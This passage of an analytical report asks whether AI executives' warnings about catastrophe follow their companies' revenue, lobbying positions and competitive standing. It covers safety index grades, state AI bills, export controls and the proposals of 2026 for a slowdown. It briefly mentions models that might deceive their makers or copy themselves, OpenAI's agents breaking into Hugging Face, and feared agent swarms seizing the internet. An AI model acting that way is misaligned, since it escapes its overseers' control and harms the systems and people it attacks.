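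The calculation also treats the nine decisions as independent, which they were not. Google owned DeepMind, Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, and Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI. People who had worked together and read the same arguments were deciding whether to sign the same statement. The grouping into laboratories and others also came after the signatures were public, which makes a low probability easier to find.

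Even a probability of one in a million would not show which way the influence runs, since alarm about AI may have led these three men to run laboratories in the first place. DeepMind's founders refused to sell to Facebook without a guarantee that an independent ethics board would oversee their work, according to the passage from Metz that Lovely reprints. They made this demand before any large company's revenue supported them.

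### Rating the leaders

The *AI Safety Index* grades companies, which should be more informative than a signature. One of its 37 indicators concerns how often, how specifically and how prominently a company and its leaders discuss the potential for catastrophe. Official blogs, testimony, interviews and signed statements count as evidence. Seven outside experts grade each company on groups of indicators, so leaders' statements have no grade of their own. The closest is the grade for information sharing, which is based on ten indicators. The table shows that grade beside each company's revenue.

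| Company | Main source of revenue | What its leaders say, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models | Among the most consistent in warning of extreme risk | B+ |
| OpenAI | Models | Sometimes discuss it; Altman slightly more optimistic than before | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Parent's advertising and cloud services | DeepMind's leaders discuss it regularly, Google's do not | B- |
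| Meta | Advertising | Muted in the past, more emphasis since 2025 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Models | Leaders increasingly engaged, the company itself silent | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Cloud services; parent's online retail | Rarely discuss it | D |
| xAI | SpaceX's satellites and rockets | Musk warns, the company itself does not | D |
| DeepSeek | Models | Founder rarely speaks, some researchers do | D- |
| Mistral | Models | Dismiss it | D- |

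Companies that sell models received both the best grade and the two worst. If revenue source predicted engagement with extreme risk, this should not happen. But the grades are a poor measure of what leaders say. xAI has a D even though Musk has warned of extinction for longer than anyone else in the table, because the grade also covers practices such as publishing the instructions that steer a model and reporting incidents.

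Some of the ten indicators reward cooperation with the institute. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether its people endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the four companies that did not answer the survey were Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. All four have a D or worse. Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk. The reviewers are not a neutral sample either, since one of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 extinction statement and at least four of the other six signed it. None of this makes the quotations wrong, but a leader who thinks extinction is a fantasy was unlikely to score well.

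The bigger gap for the question of revenue is that the institute does not rate Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon or Apple. Its ratings therefore include no chip sellers. Among the American companies whose leaders have consistently been calm about risk, they cover only Meta and the Google half of Google DeepMind.

### Essays by executives

Pérez-Urbina coded executives' longer writing. He started with 19 people: the chief executives and technology chiefs of the leading AI companies and of Nvidia, partners at four venture capital firms, and Zuckerberg and Musk. He looked for opinion articles, blog posts and book chapters of at least 750 words published since 2017, found 32, and kept two each from the seven people who had written most on the subject. Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI are company leaders, and Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja are investors.

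He then labelled individual sentences. One set of labels marks faith in technology, such as promising a utopian future or claiming that technology drives all progress, and each has an opposite for sentences that contradict it. A second set marks whether an author admits, refutes or dismisses a worry about AI, or proposes a technological or non-technological remedy. He weighted the labels, adjusted for text length and subtracted the critical total from the enthusiastic one. A high score means what he calls techno-supremacy, an excessive trust in technology to solve social problems.

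In 13 of the 14 texts, the author admitted some risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology, most notably by proposing more technology. Andreessen admitted no risk in the remaining text, his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Pérez-Urbina calls pairing a risk with a technical fix "particularly insidious", because with repetition the fix comes to seem like the only natural response.

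This is useful evidence that executives rarely stop at a warning, but much weaker evidence of whether they are sincere. Under his weights, a sentence that admits a risk counts one point against techno-supremacy, and a sentence that proposes a technical solution counts two points for it. An author who writes that models might deceive their makers and then describes a test for deception therefore scores as a techno-supremacist on balance. But someone who was frightened of AI and had spent years on technical safety research would write the same two sentences, and so would someone who wanted to sell the test.

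The scores varied even when the main source of revenue was the same. Amodei's and Altman's companies both sold models, but Amodei's remarks at the British government's 2023 AI safety summit were the most critical of the 14 texts, and Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* was among the most enthusiastic. Pichai moved from slightly critical in 2020 to strongly enthusiastic in 2025, while advertising remained Google's main business. Some of this variation must be due to the occasion, since a speech at a safety summit calls for a different tone from a post on one's own website. Pérez-Urbina gives a similar warning about comparing texts.

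Suleyman was the only author whose score fell after the launch of ChatGPT. His job at Microsoft can't explain the fall, because he joined in March 2024 and his two texts date from September 2023 and January 2024. He was then running Inflection AI, a start-up with its own model. The study includes nothing by Huang, Zuckerberg, Nadella, Musk or Hassabis. Hassabis and Musk had published no qualifying essay, and because the study selects people who write long essays, it leaves out those who prefer interviews and social media.

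### What the collections leave out

Anyone who compiles quotations by hand chooses which ones represent each person. In his essay, Lovely represented Nadella with the WIRED interview, in which Nadella was not at all worried. A reader sent in the CBS interview, in which Nadella called runaway AI a real problem, and Lovely added it to the compilation. Without it, Nadella would look less worried than he was. Nobody knows how many similar passages old interviews with Jassy or Zuckerberg contain. A better study would draw a random sample from everything each leader said in a given period and hide the speakers' names from the raters.

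Silence is even harder to classify. Lovely found no public statement on extinction from C. C. Wei, the head of TSMC, which manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, or from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Cook avoided the question. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, and Beijing has told his company not to talk to the media without approval. It would be wrong to count all four as reassuring, because Liang may not be free to speak. But excluding them would also be a mistake, because the reassurance account predicts that leaders who think the subject is bad for business will avoid it.

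All these sources together cover at most a dozen or so companies that matter, and more careful reading would not change that. Classifying each company by just three yes-or-no questions (whether it sells models, whether new rules would hurt it, and whether it is ahead of its rivals) gives eight kinds of company, with an average of fewer than two in each. In May 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic differed from Amazon and Apple in what they sold, how badly they needed investors, and why their founders had started them, and counting signatures cannot separate the effects of those differences.

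## Regulatory exposure: calls for regulation set beside lobbying

A dozen companies are too few to compare by what they sell, but each has taken positions on many proposed rules. A chief executive can warn of extinction in a speech without committing the company to any policy, but a letter asking a governor to veto a bill commits it to a position that anyone can compare with the speech.

### How a rule could change what a leader says

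Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry bends regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's. *In Defense of the Revolving Door* (Wang, 2026) attributes a similar definition to Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. Wang adds that the term always carries a judgement, because it implies that the industry's wishes are an illegitimate basis for policy.

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its classic form in 1971. A change in the rules may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a handful of companies and very little to any one member of the public, so the companies lobby hard and the public mostly doesn't. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains that his argument did not depend on corrupt officials. Stigler thought industries wanted the state, among other things, to control the entry of new rivals. The usual example is American aviation,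 where the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years, as the columnist Erick Erickson recalls in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026).

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related strategy, raising rivals' costs. A company can profit from a cost that it also has to pay, as long as the cost raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own average cost. Suppose a rule makes every AI developer, whatever its size, spend $10 million a year on audits and paperwork. Anthropic would pay about 0.03 percent of its annual revenue, based on its pace in the first half of 2026. A start-up with annual revenue of $50 million would pay 20 percent and might give up. If half of every extra dollar of sales were profit, Anthropic would recover its whole cost by winning $20 million in sales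 from other companies. The leader of a company in that position has a reason to want the rule and to describe the danger that would justify it.

The main American bills exempt small companies, so the start-up in the example would pay nothing. California's SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the heaviest duties in its successor, SB 53, fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such rules can still burden a well-funded challenger just reaching the frontier. They can also burden companies that release open weights, because nobody can shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded.

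A rule that would delay a company's own product gives its leaders a reason to reassure the public about risk. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers earn back much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If that period lasts six months, an eight-week government review would take up nearly a third of it. Licensing could therefore hold back the company that asked for it as well as keep challengers out, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

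Sincere belief and self-interest can also lead people to support the same law. Economists call this "bootleggers and Baptists", after the American campaigns to ban Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists backed on principle and bootleggers for profit. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this idea to AI safety, and worries that safety advocates' fears give established companies a respectable cover for supporting rules that favour them. A leader could believe the warnings while the company profits from the rules, so evidence for either the prior-belief account or the regulatory-advantage account would not refute the other. A better test is whether a leader's statements change when the proposed rule changes.

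### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

If Metz is right that Zuckerberg wanted to avoid alarming lawmakers, the earliest case is his attempt to calm Musk's fears about AI over dinner in 2014. It fits the idea that a company will play down the risks when it fears regulation. But Congress was not considering any serious AI bill at the time, so there is no lobbying position to compare it with.

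At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, a senator asked Altman what he would do if he were in charge. Altman proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences for any AI effort above a certain scale (AI Impacts, 2023). He also called for independent audits, and for tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself onto other computers.

The proposal mostly would not have applied to the products OpenAI was already selling. In written answers after the hearing, Altman supported licensing for "future generations" of the most capable models, and OpenAI repeated this in a comment to the Commerce Department in June. Altman rejected a six-month pause because the company saw no reason not to train its next model. He wanted developers to share legal liability with users and with companies that build on their models, and warned that an overly strict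 framework could stifle useful AI.

OpenAI had been making a similar distinction in Europe, with less publicity. Documents obtained by *TIME* magazine show that in 2022 it told officials drafting the EU's AI Act that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. A high-risk classification would have brought stringent legal duties. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

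OpenAI's Senate testimony and its European lobbying are easier to reconcile than critics often suggest, because in both places the company wanted the heaviest duties to fall on future systems and not on its current product. That position is consistent with believing that GPT-3 was harmless but its successors might not be, and also with the market leader of 2023 wanting a say in who could build the next model.

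One exchange in the Senate fits the regulatory-advantage account poorly. Senator Richard Blumenthal said his biggest nightmare was the effect on jobs and asked Altman for his. Altman talked only about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was also testifying, told the senators that this was not Altman's worst fear, and Altman then spoke vaguely of "significant harm to the world". If Altman had come to frighten legislators into passing a licensing law, this would have been a good time to mention extinction. He signed the extinction statement two weeks later, but it was not addressed to legislators or any other specific audience.

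### State bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut those models down, and face lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, with OpenAI arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk said the state should probably pass it.

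In July, Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, including the removal of the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Critics who say Anthropic opposed the bill are describing its position in July. They are right that the company weakened the bill before saying anything favourable about it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

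Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk had all warned of existential danger, yet the companies they led or spoke for split two against two over the bill. The simplest version of capture theory predicts this split no better than their warnings do, since OpenAI and Google were among the companies best able to afford the paperwork and both wanted the bill stopped. Meta's opposition is easier to explain, because a company that releases a model's weights would struggle to meet a duty to keep control of that model.

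SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It has no equivalent of the shutdown requirement, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. OpenAI asked the state to treat companies that followed comparable federal or European agreements as compliant.

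Anthropic had published its own safety framework in 2023, so the law required little new of it while obliging its competitors to keep publishing theirs. This is the best evidence from the state bills that Anthropic favoured rules that suited it. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks too, so the law added little work for them. A $1 million fine would also be an odd way to try to harm a company as large as Meta.

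New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and signed it in December. Anthropic and OpenAI then both welcomed it while asking for a federal standard. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would not normally ask legislators to spare the smaller ones, unless it needed to appear fair. Altman had also told senators in 2023 that new laws should not hold back smaller companies or open-source models.

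### From licences to "disastrous"

In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead in the technology. In his Senate testimony two years earlier, he had proposed an agency that could withhold a licence.

His testimony that year matched OpenAI's lobbying. In March the company had asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. The politics had changed since 2023, because President Trump had revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety and the Senate committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was hostile to European-style rules. The competition had changed too, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model in January that came close to the best American ones.

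Altman's statements about the danger itself had changed much less than his positions on regulation. The Future of Life Institute found him only slightly more optimistic than before. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that he responded favourably in September 2026 to Amodei's plan for regulating and slowing the industry. Over three years he had supported government control, opposed it, and then supported some version of it again, but for most of that time he had described AI as potentially catastrophic. Regulatory exposure may explain much of his policy record, but it explains less of what he said about risk.

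Amodei went against an apparent commercial interest in the same period. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have freed Anthropic from the rules California was then writing. Amodei argued in *The New York Times* that the ban was too blunt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. His opposition could still have been self-interested if Anthropic expected to shape the state laws, but by that reasoning any position on any bill would count as self-interest.

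### Chips for China

Nvidia's public statements match its lobbying more closely than any other company's. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which has cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales. In September 2023 its chief scientist, William Dally, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He asked them to balance national security against preserving the American lead, according to transcripts analysed in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026). He also dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction. In May 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure, and in July he said there was no need to worry about the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips, because it could not rely on a supply that the US government might cut off.

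Each of these claims about risk supports a case against the controls. Restricting chips is pointless if AI is already everywhere, and unnecessary if the Chinese army won't use them. The remark about the army is especially significant because it concerns deliberate misuse, which the controls are meant to prevent. Huang may believe what he says, but the controls were already in place even when he gave his calm interview in November 2023.

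Amodei, by contrast, has argued for strict export controls, and in January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Export controls are a clearer example of a rule that suits Anthropic than the California bills its critics usually cite. They hold back DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese competitors, and they cost Anthropic little because it doesn't sell chips. But his position risks antagonizing Nvidia, a chipmaker that had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic two months before he made the comparison.

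### Money in the 2026 midterms

Both camps also paid for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one light federal standard in place of state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own committees, mainly on state races.

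Meta's and Anthropic's political spending matches what their leaders had been saying about regulation. OpenAI's case is less clear, because Brockman gave to the committee as an individual and the company did not give. An observer who knew only about Brockman's donation would have expected OpenAI's leaders to play down risk, but Altman kept warning about it.

Political spending is better evidence than a speech because it costs money, but the amounts are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's $20 million was about 0.06 percent of its annual revenue at its early 2026 rate. A company could spend that much out of conviction or as insurance.

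### What interviews, hearings and comments show

Individual cases are easy to cherry-pick, and a few researchers have tried to be more systematic. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies gain influence. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means deciding what policymakers talk about. Thirteen named advocacy such as lobbying, ten the industry's hold on academic research, and nine its control over information. Seven mentioned the high status of people in the industry, and seven mentioned the media.

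These opinions come from a small sample and predate most of the events described here, but the experts' main worry is still informative. They mostly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others, whereas most popular versions of the regulatory-advantage account assume that the companies want more rules.

Leach's study comes closest to examining what leaders tell legislators. It covers about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages of one to six lines into themes and found three ideas, none of them about catastrophe, that industry witnesses kept expressing and senators kept adopting: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it.

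Senators sometimes dropped the industry's own caveats. Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer or solve climate change. At a later hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen". This resembles what Wang, following the legal scholar James Kwak, calls cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's unstated assumptions.

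Leach coded the material alone and prints examples without saying how often each theme occurred. Leach reports 21 witnesses when describing the method, but describes industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants in the results. The examples include nothing from Amodei, who told the second hearing that AI might within a few years help people build biological weapons. The most extravagant promise came from an academic, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who valued general AI at $14 quadrillion or more and has also warned for years that it could be disastrous. The hearings were therefore less uniformly optimistic than the three themes suggest, but the pattern is still hard to reconcile with a campaign of fear.

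A broader study of capture is consistent with this. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that people most often justify capture by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Companies that want fewer rules make these arguments.

Warnings could still help the industry by steering governments towards voluntary measures. The AI Now Institute argues in *recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that official concern about existential risk strengthened governments' ties to technology companies. Most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by industry. Scale AI, for example, helped develop tests for the British and American government safety institutes. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge similarly argued in 2025 that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that suit the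 companies. If so, companies would benefit from saying both that the danger is real and that they are managing it.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises Yew and Judge's argument but looks for regulatory capture elsewhere, in the public comments that American agencies must usually invite on the rules they propose. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after discarding short and duplicate ones. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical information, business comments should have contained the most evidence.

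At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations had between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work, but most of their own research that they cited had not yet passed peer review.

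This is decent evidence against capture by public comment alone, but it reveals little about capture by other means. Tran and colleagues note that companies have far better access than other groups to legislators and the media. Trade associations, which usually represent the same companies, cited laws more than three times as often as businesses did, so some firms may leave the documented arguments to their associations. Citation counts also can't show which comments persuaded anybody.

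### Whether the September proposals count as capture

Amodei's plan of September 2026 restarted the argument about regulatory capture. The economist Alex Tabarrok argued that the standard model of capture did not apply. His colleague Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, agreed but thought Tabarrok had overlooked the rivalry between the leaders. The comparison with aviation gives Tabarrok's claim some support, because the airlines had a board that controlled entry to their market and set their fares, while American AI companies have no comparable agency to capture.

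Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business already has "custody" of the regulations because it created them. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* makes a similar point, citing the policy analyst Adam Thierer. The legal scholars Elettra Bietti and Anne Bellon go further, arguing that public institutions increasingly depend on AI companies for information and infrastructure, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026). In a small example of this dependence, Altman offered during his 2023 testimony to give a senator's office a longer list of dangerous capabilities to test for.

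Two events of 2026 support Carney. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body to assess models before release, modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical blog post, objects that the laboratories would pay for the body and write its tests. Then on 29 September, less than three weeks after several industry leaders had called for a slowdown, executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. The companies may have wanted more and accepted what the president offered, but unenforceable promises suit them either way.

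Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, offers a third reading in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). The companies want permission to coordinate despite antitrust law, a new regulator that deals only with AI, and federal law that overrides the states'. She points out that each request would replace a law that already applies to them with one that doesn't exist yet. She thinks this would be worth trillions of dollars, partly because new regulators are easier to control than old ones. She also attributes the requests to habit, since American law has shielded internet companies from much ordinary liability for 30 years, and to ignorance of how courts deter dangerous products.

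Teachout's reading fits the record better than the usual story about licences and small rivals. It explains why OpenAI could support a federal licensing agency in 2023 and oppose California's liability bill in 2024. It works less well for the industry, because the companies did not all ask for the same things. Other companies wanted a ban on state laws, which Amodei opposed, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and gave money to candidates who favour regulation. Her argument applies most clearly to Anthropic on antitrust, where the company did ask for relief.

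Amodei has answered the charge of regulatory capture by writing, in a passage quoted by *taxi driver*, that people who equate regulation with capture "often underrate the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes". That is a fair point about regulation in general, but it doesn't settle who would make the process objective. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. That seems reasonable for anyone who finds the danger plausible and the companies hard to trust.

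Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve commercial interests. The LessWrong forum post *reverse regulatory capture* applies the term to companies that complain about capture to defeat a rule they dislike. Mensch's claim that large companies exaggerate danger to lock out smaller ones may be true, but Mistral would benefit if legislators believed it.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

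The distraction account includes a claim about the effects of talk of extinction and a claim about companies' motives. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested the claim about effects by reconstructing the argument step by step. Critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, shifts public discussion to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each alleged effect, the researchers asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it drew attention away from present harms.

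They found most of the links weak. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than warnings do. Executives had also dominated debates over tobacco and energy, usually by minimising risk. In California, Newsom vetoed the bill about catastrophic harm and signed several about deepfakes, roughly the opposite of what the distraction account predicts. Attention to present harms had also held steady or grown as concern about extinction rose.

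One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. They also concede that the two concerns sometimes compete. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. They show only that any diversion was not large enough to see in legislation or public interest, and a small one would be very hard to detect.

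The claim about motives predicts that company leaders will stay silent on surveillance and copyright. It fails for Anthropic on surveillance, which was one subject of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. It fits copyright better, since neither Altman nor Amodei presents the use of other people's work as a major danger of AI. But when OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to protect its right to train on copyrighted material, it argued that America would otherwise lose to China, rather than invoking the risk of extinction.

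Leach found that present harms, from automated scams against older people to pollution near data centres, were indeed sidelined in the Senate hearings, mostly by talk of AI's promised benefits. If legislators neglected those harms, hopes of curing cancer are at least as likely to be the reason as fears of extinction.

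## Competitive position: leaders, followers, open weights and the need for investors

OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products and face the same laws, yet they took opposite sides on SB 53. Revenue source and regulatory exposure therefore don't fully explain the companies' positions, and competitive position may explain some of the difference. A company's desire to slow AI development presumably depends on how far ahead or behind it is, and its leader may describe the danger accordingly.

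### What each position predicts

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If every company stops work for six weeks, the leader keeps its three-month lead, but if the leader stops alone, it loses half of it. A leader should therefore favour a slowdown that binds every company and avoid slowing down alone.

A follower gains from a pause that stops only work beyond the present frontier, because it can keep training until it catches up while the leader waits. It should oppose a rule that freezes every company at its current level, since that would keep it behind.

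Rules on release hurt a company that publishes its models' weights, because it can't take back copies that others have downloaded. If business models predict what leaders say, this company's leaders should be expected to say that open models are safe, or at least safer than closed ones.

A company that needs investors gains from seeming powerful, since investors are paying for future products, but it doesn't gain from seeming unable to control what it makes. If business models predict what leaders say about risk, its leaders should describe AI as immensely capable and the danger as either manageable or the fault of other companies.

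Except for the one about investors, these predictions are mainly about policy. They apply to risk statements only if leaders choose their claims about danger to support the rules they want.

### The pause letter and xAI

Musk registered his AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, which he had signed. He announced xAI in July, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. Critics have treated this sequence as proof that he wanted time to catch up.

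The wording of the letter helps their case. It asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before, for six months. A company with no model could spend that time hiring researchers, buying chips and training anything up to GPT-4's level. The first Grok model was weaker than GPT-4 in xAI's published tests, so the pause would not have delayed it even if every laboratory had obeyed. Musk later said he had expected the letter to be futile and had only wanted his recommendation on record.

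But the heads of Google, Meta and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter in March 2023, when nearly every AI company trailed OpenAI. If followers want pauses, they should have signed. Google can still fit the prediction, because it was close enough to the frontier that its next model would probably have exceeded the letter's limit. Meta is harder to fit, because the model it released that July was still weaker than GPT-4.

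Anthropic was also a follower then, and it was looking for money. The company argued in a pitch to investors, reported by TechCrunch in April 2023, that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. A pause would have been awkward for a start-up with that pitch. Amodei gives a different reason for objecting to the 2023 proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that began the September debate. He says the proposal "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

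Anthropic's chief executive asked for a slowdown only once his company was ahead. That timing is what we would expect if a slowdown serves the leader's interest rather than the followers'. We would also expect it if he meant what he wrote about bacteria, because the models improved over the same three years in which Anthropic overtook its rivals.

Musk's competitive position explains why a pause would have suited him, but not why he thought AI was dangerous. He had been calling it dangerous for nine years by then, and he continued to after xAI had its own models to sell.

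### Meta opens its weights, then closes some

Meta made its fullest case for open weights in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1. In a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them. He extended this argument to science-fiction catastrophes, which he classed as a form of unintentional harm. He also openly gave business reasons. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost OpenAI, and it did not want to depend on a competitor's technology as it had depended on Apple's phones.

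A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg sounded more cautious. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then, Llama 4 had disappointed many developers and Meta had hired new leaders for its AI work. The company kept some of its later models closed.

The strongest warning from anyone senior at Meta came in July 2026, when its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. In an added comment, he wrote that the laboratories were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and that this would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". LeCun, who held the job in 2024, would probably not have written that.

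Meta's leaders played down the danger of AI when rules on releasing models would have hurt the company, and talked about the danger more after they started withholding models. This fits the prediction about open weights well. Citing danger also gives a company a respectable reason to stop giving away expensive models.

Two facts count against the view that Meta's later caution was purely convenient. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024, before the policy changed, that Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed qualitatively and release became irresponsible, so his later caution was at least consistent with his earlier position. Zhao came to Meta from OpenAI, where senior people had talked about extreme risk for years, and he may have brought his opinions with him.

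Other publishers of open weights are divided. Mistral's Mensch fits the prediction, with his talk of "distraction tactics". But Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, signed the call to ban the development of superintelligence.

### The summer before the slowdown call

In early June 2026, two months after overtaking OpenAI in business customers, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, in a blog post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab". The two positions differ roughly as one would expect from a leader and the company it had just overtaken.

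The difference had mostly disappeared by the end of July. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 employees signed, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

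OpenAI's competitive position had hardly changed in those eight weeks, but its own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Altman's July call for Washington to set the pace was also less of a reversal than it looks, because OpenAI had proposed the same thing in June.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather all of them slow down than none, but does best if it carries on while the others slow down. Any company can therefore call for a joint slowdown at little risk to itself, whatever its competitive position. The risk becomes large only when it slows down before it knows what the others will do.

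### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The immediate trigger was the resignation in September of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, who called for a pause in a post on X and accused industry leaders of "gambling with our lives". Days later, on 12 September, Amodei published his essay, and Altman and Musk backed it the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). The resignation may well have determined when the essay appeared, but it can't have produced the position, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both largely reached by July.

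Amodei gave two other reasons. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

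His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments removing the legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

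In the essay, Amodei came close to stating the leading company's interest outright. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He had good reason to say this even if he cared nothing for Anthropic's lead, because neither his rivals nor the White House would accept a plan that made them give up their own advantage. Still, if no company loses commercial advantage in a slowdown, the leading company keeps its lead.

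### The replies

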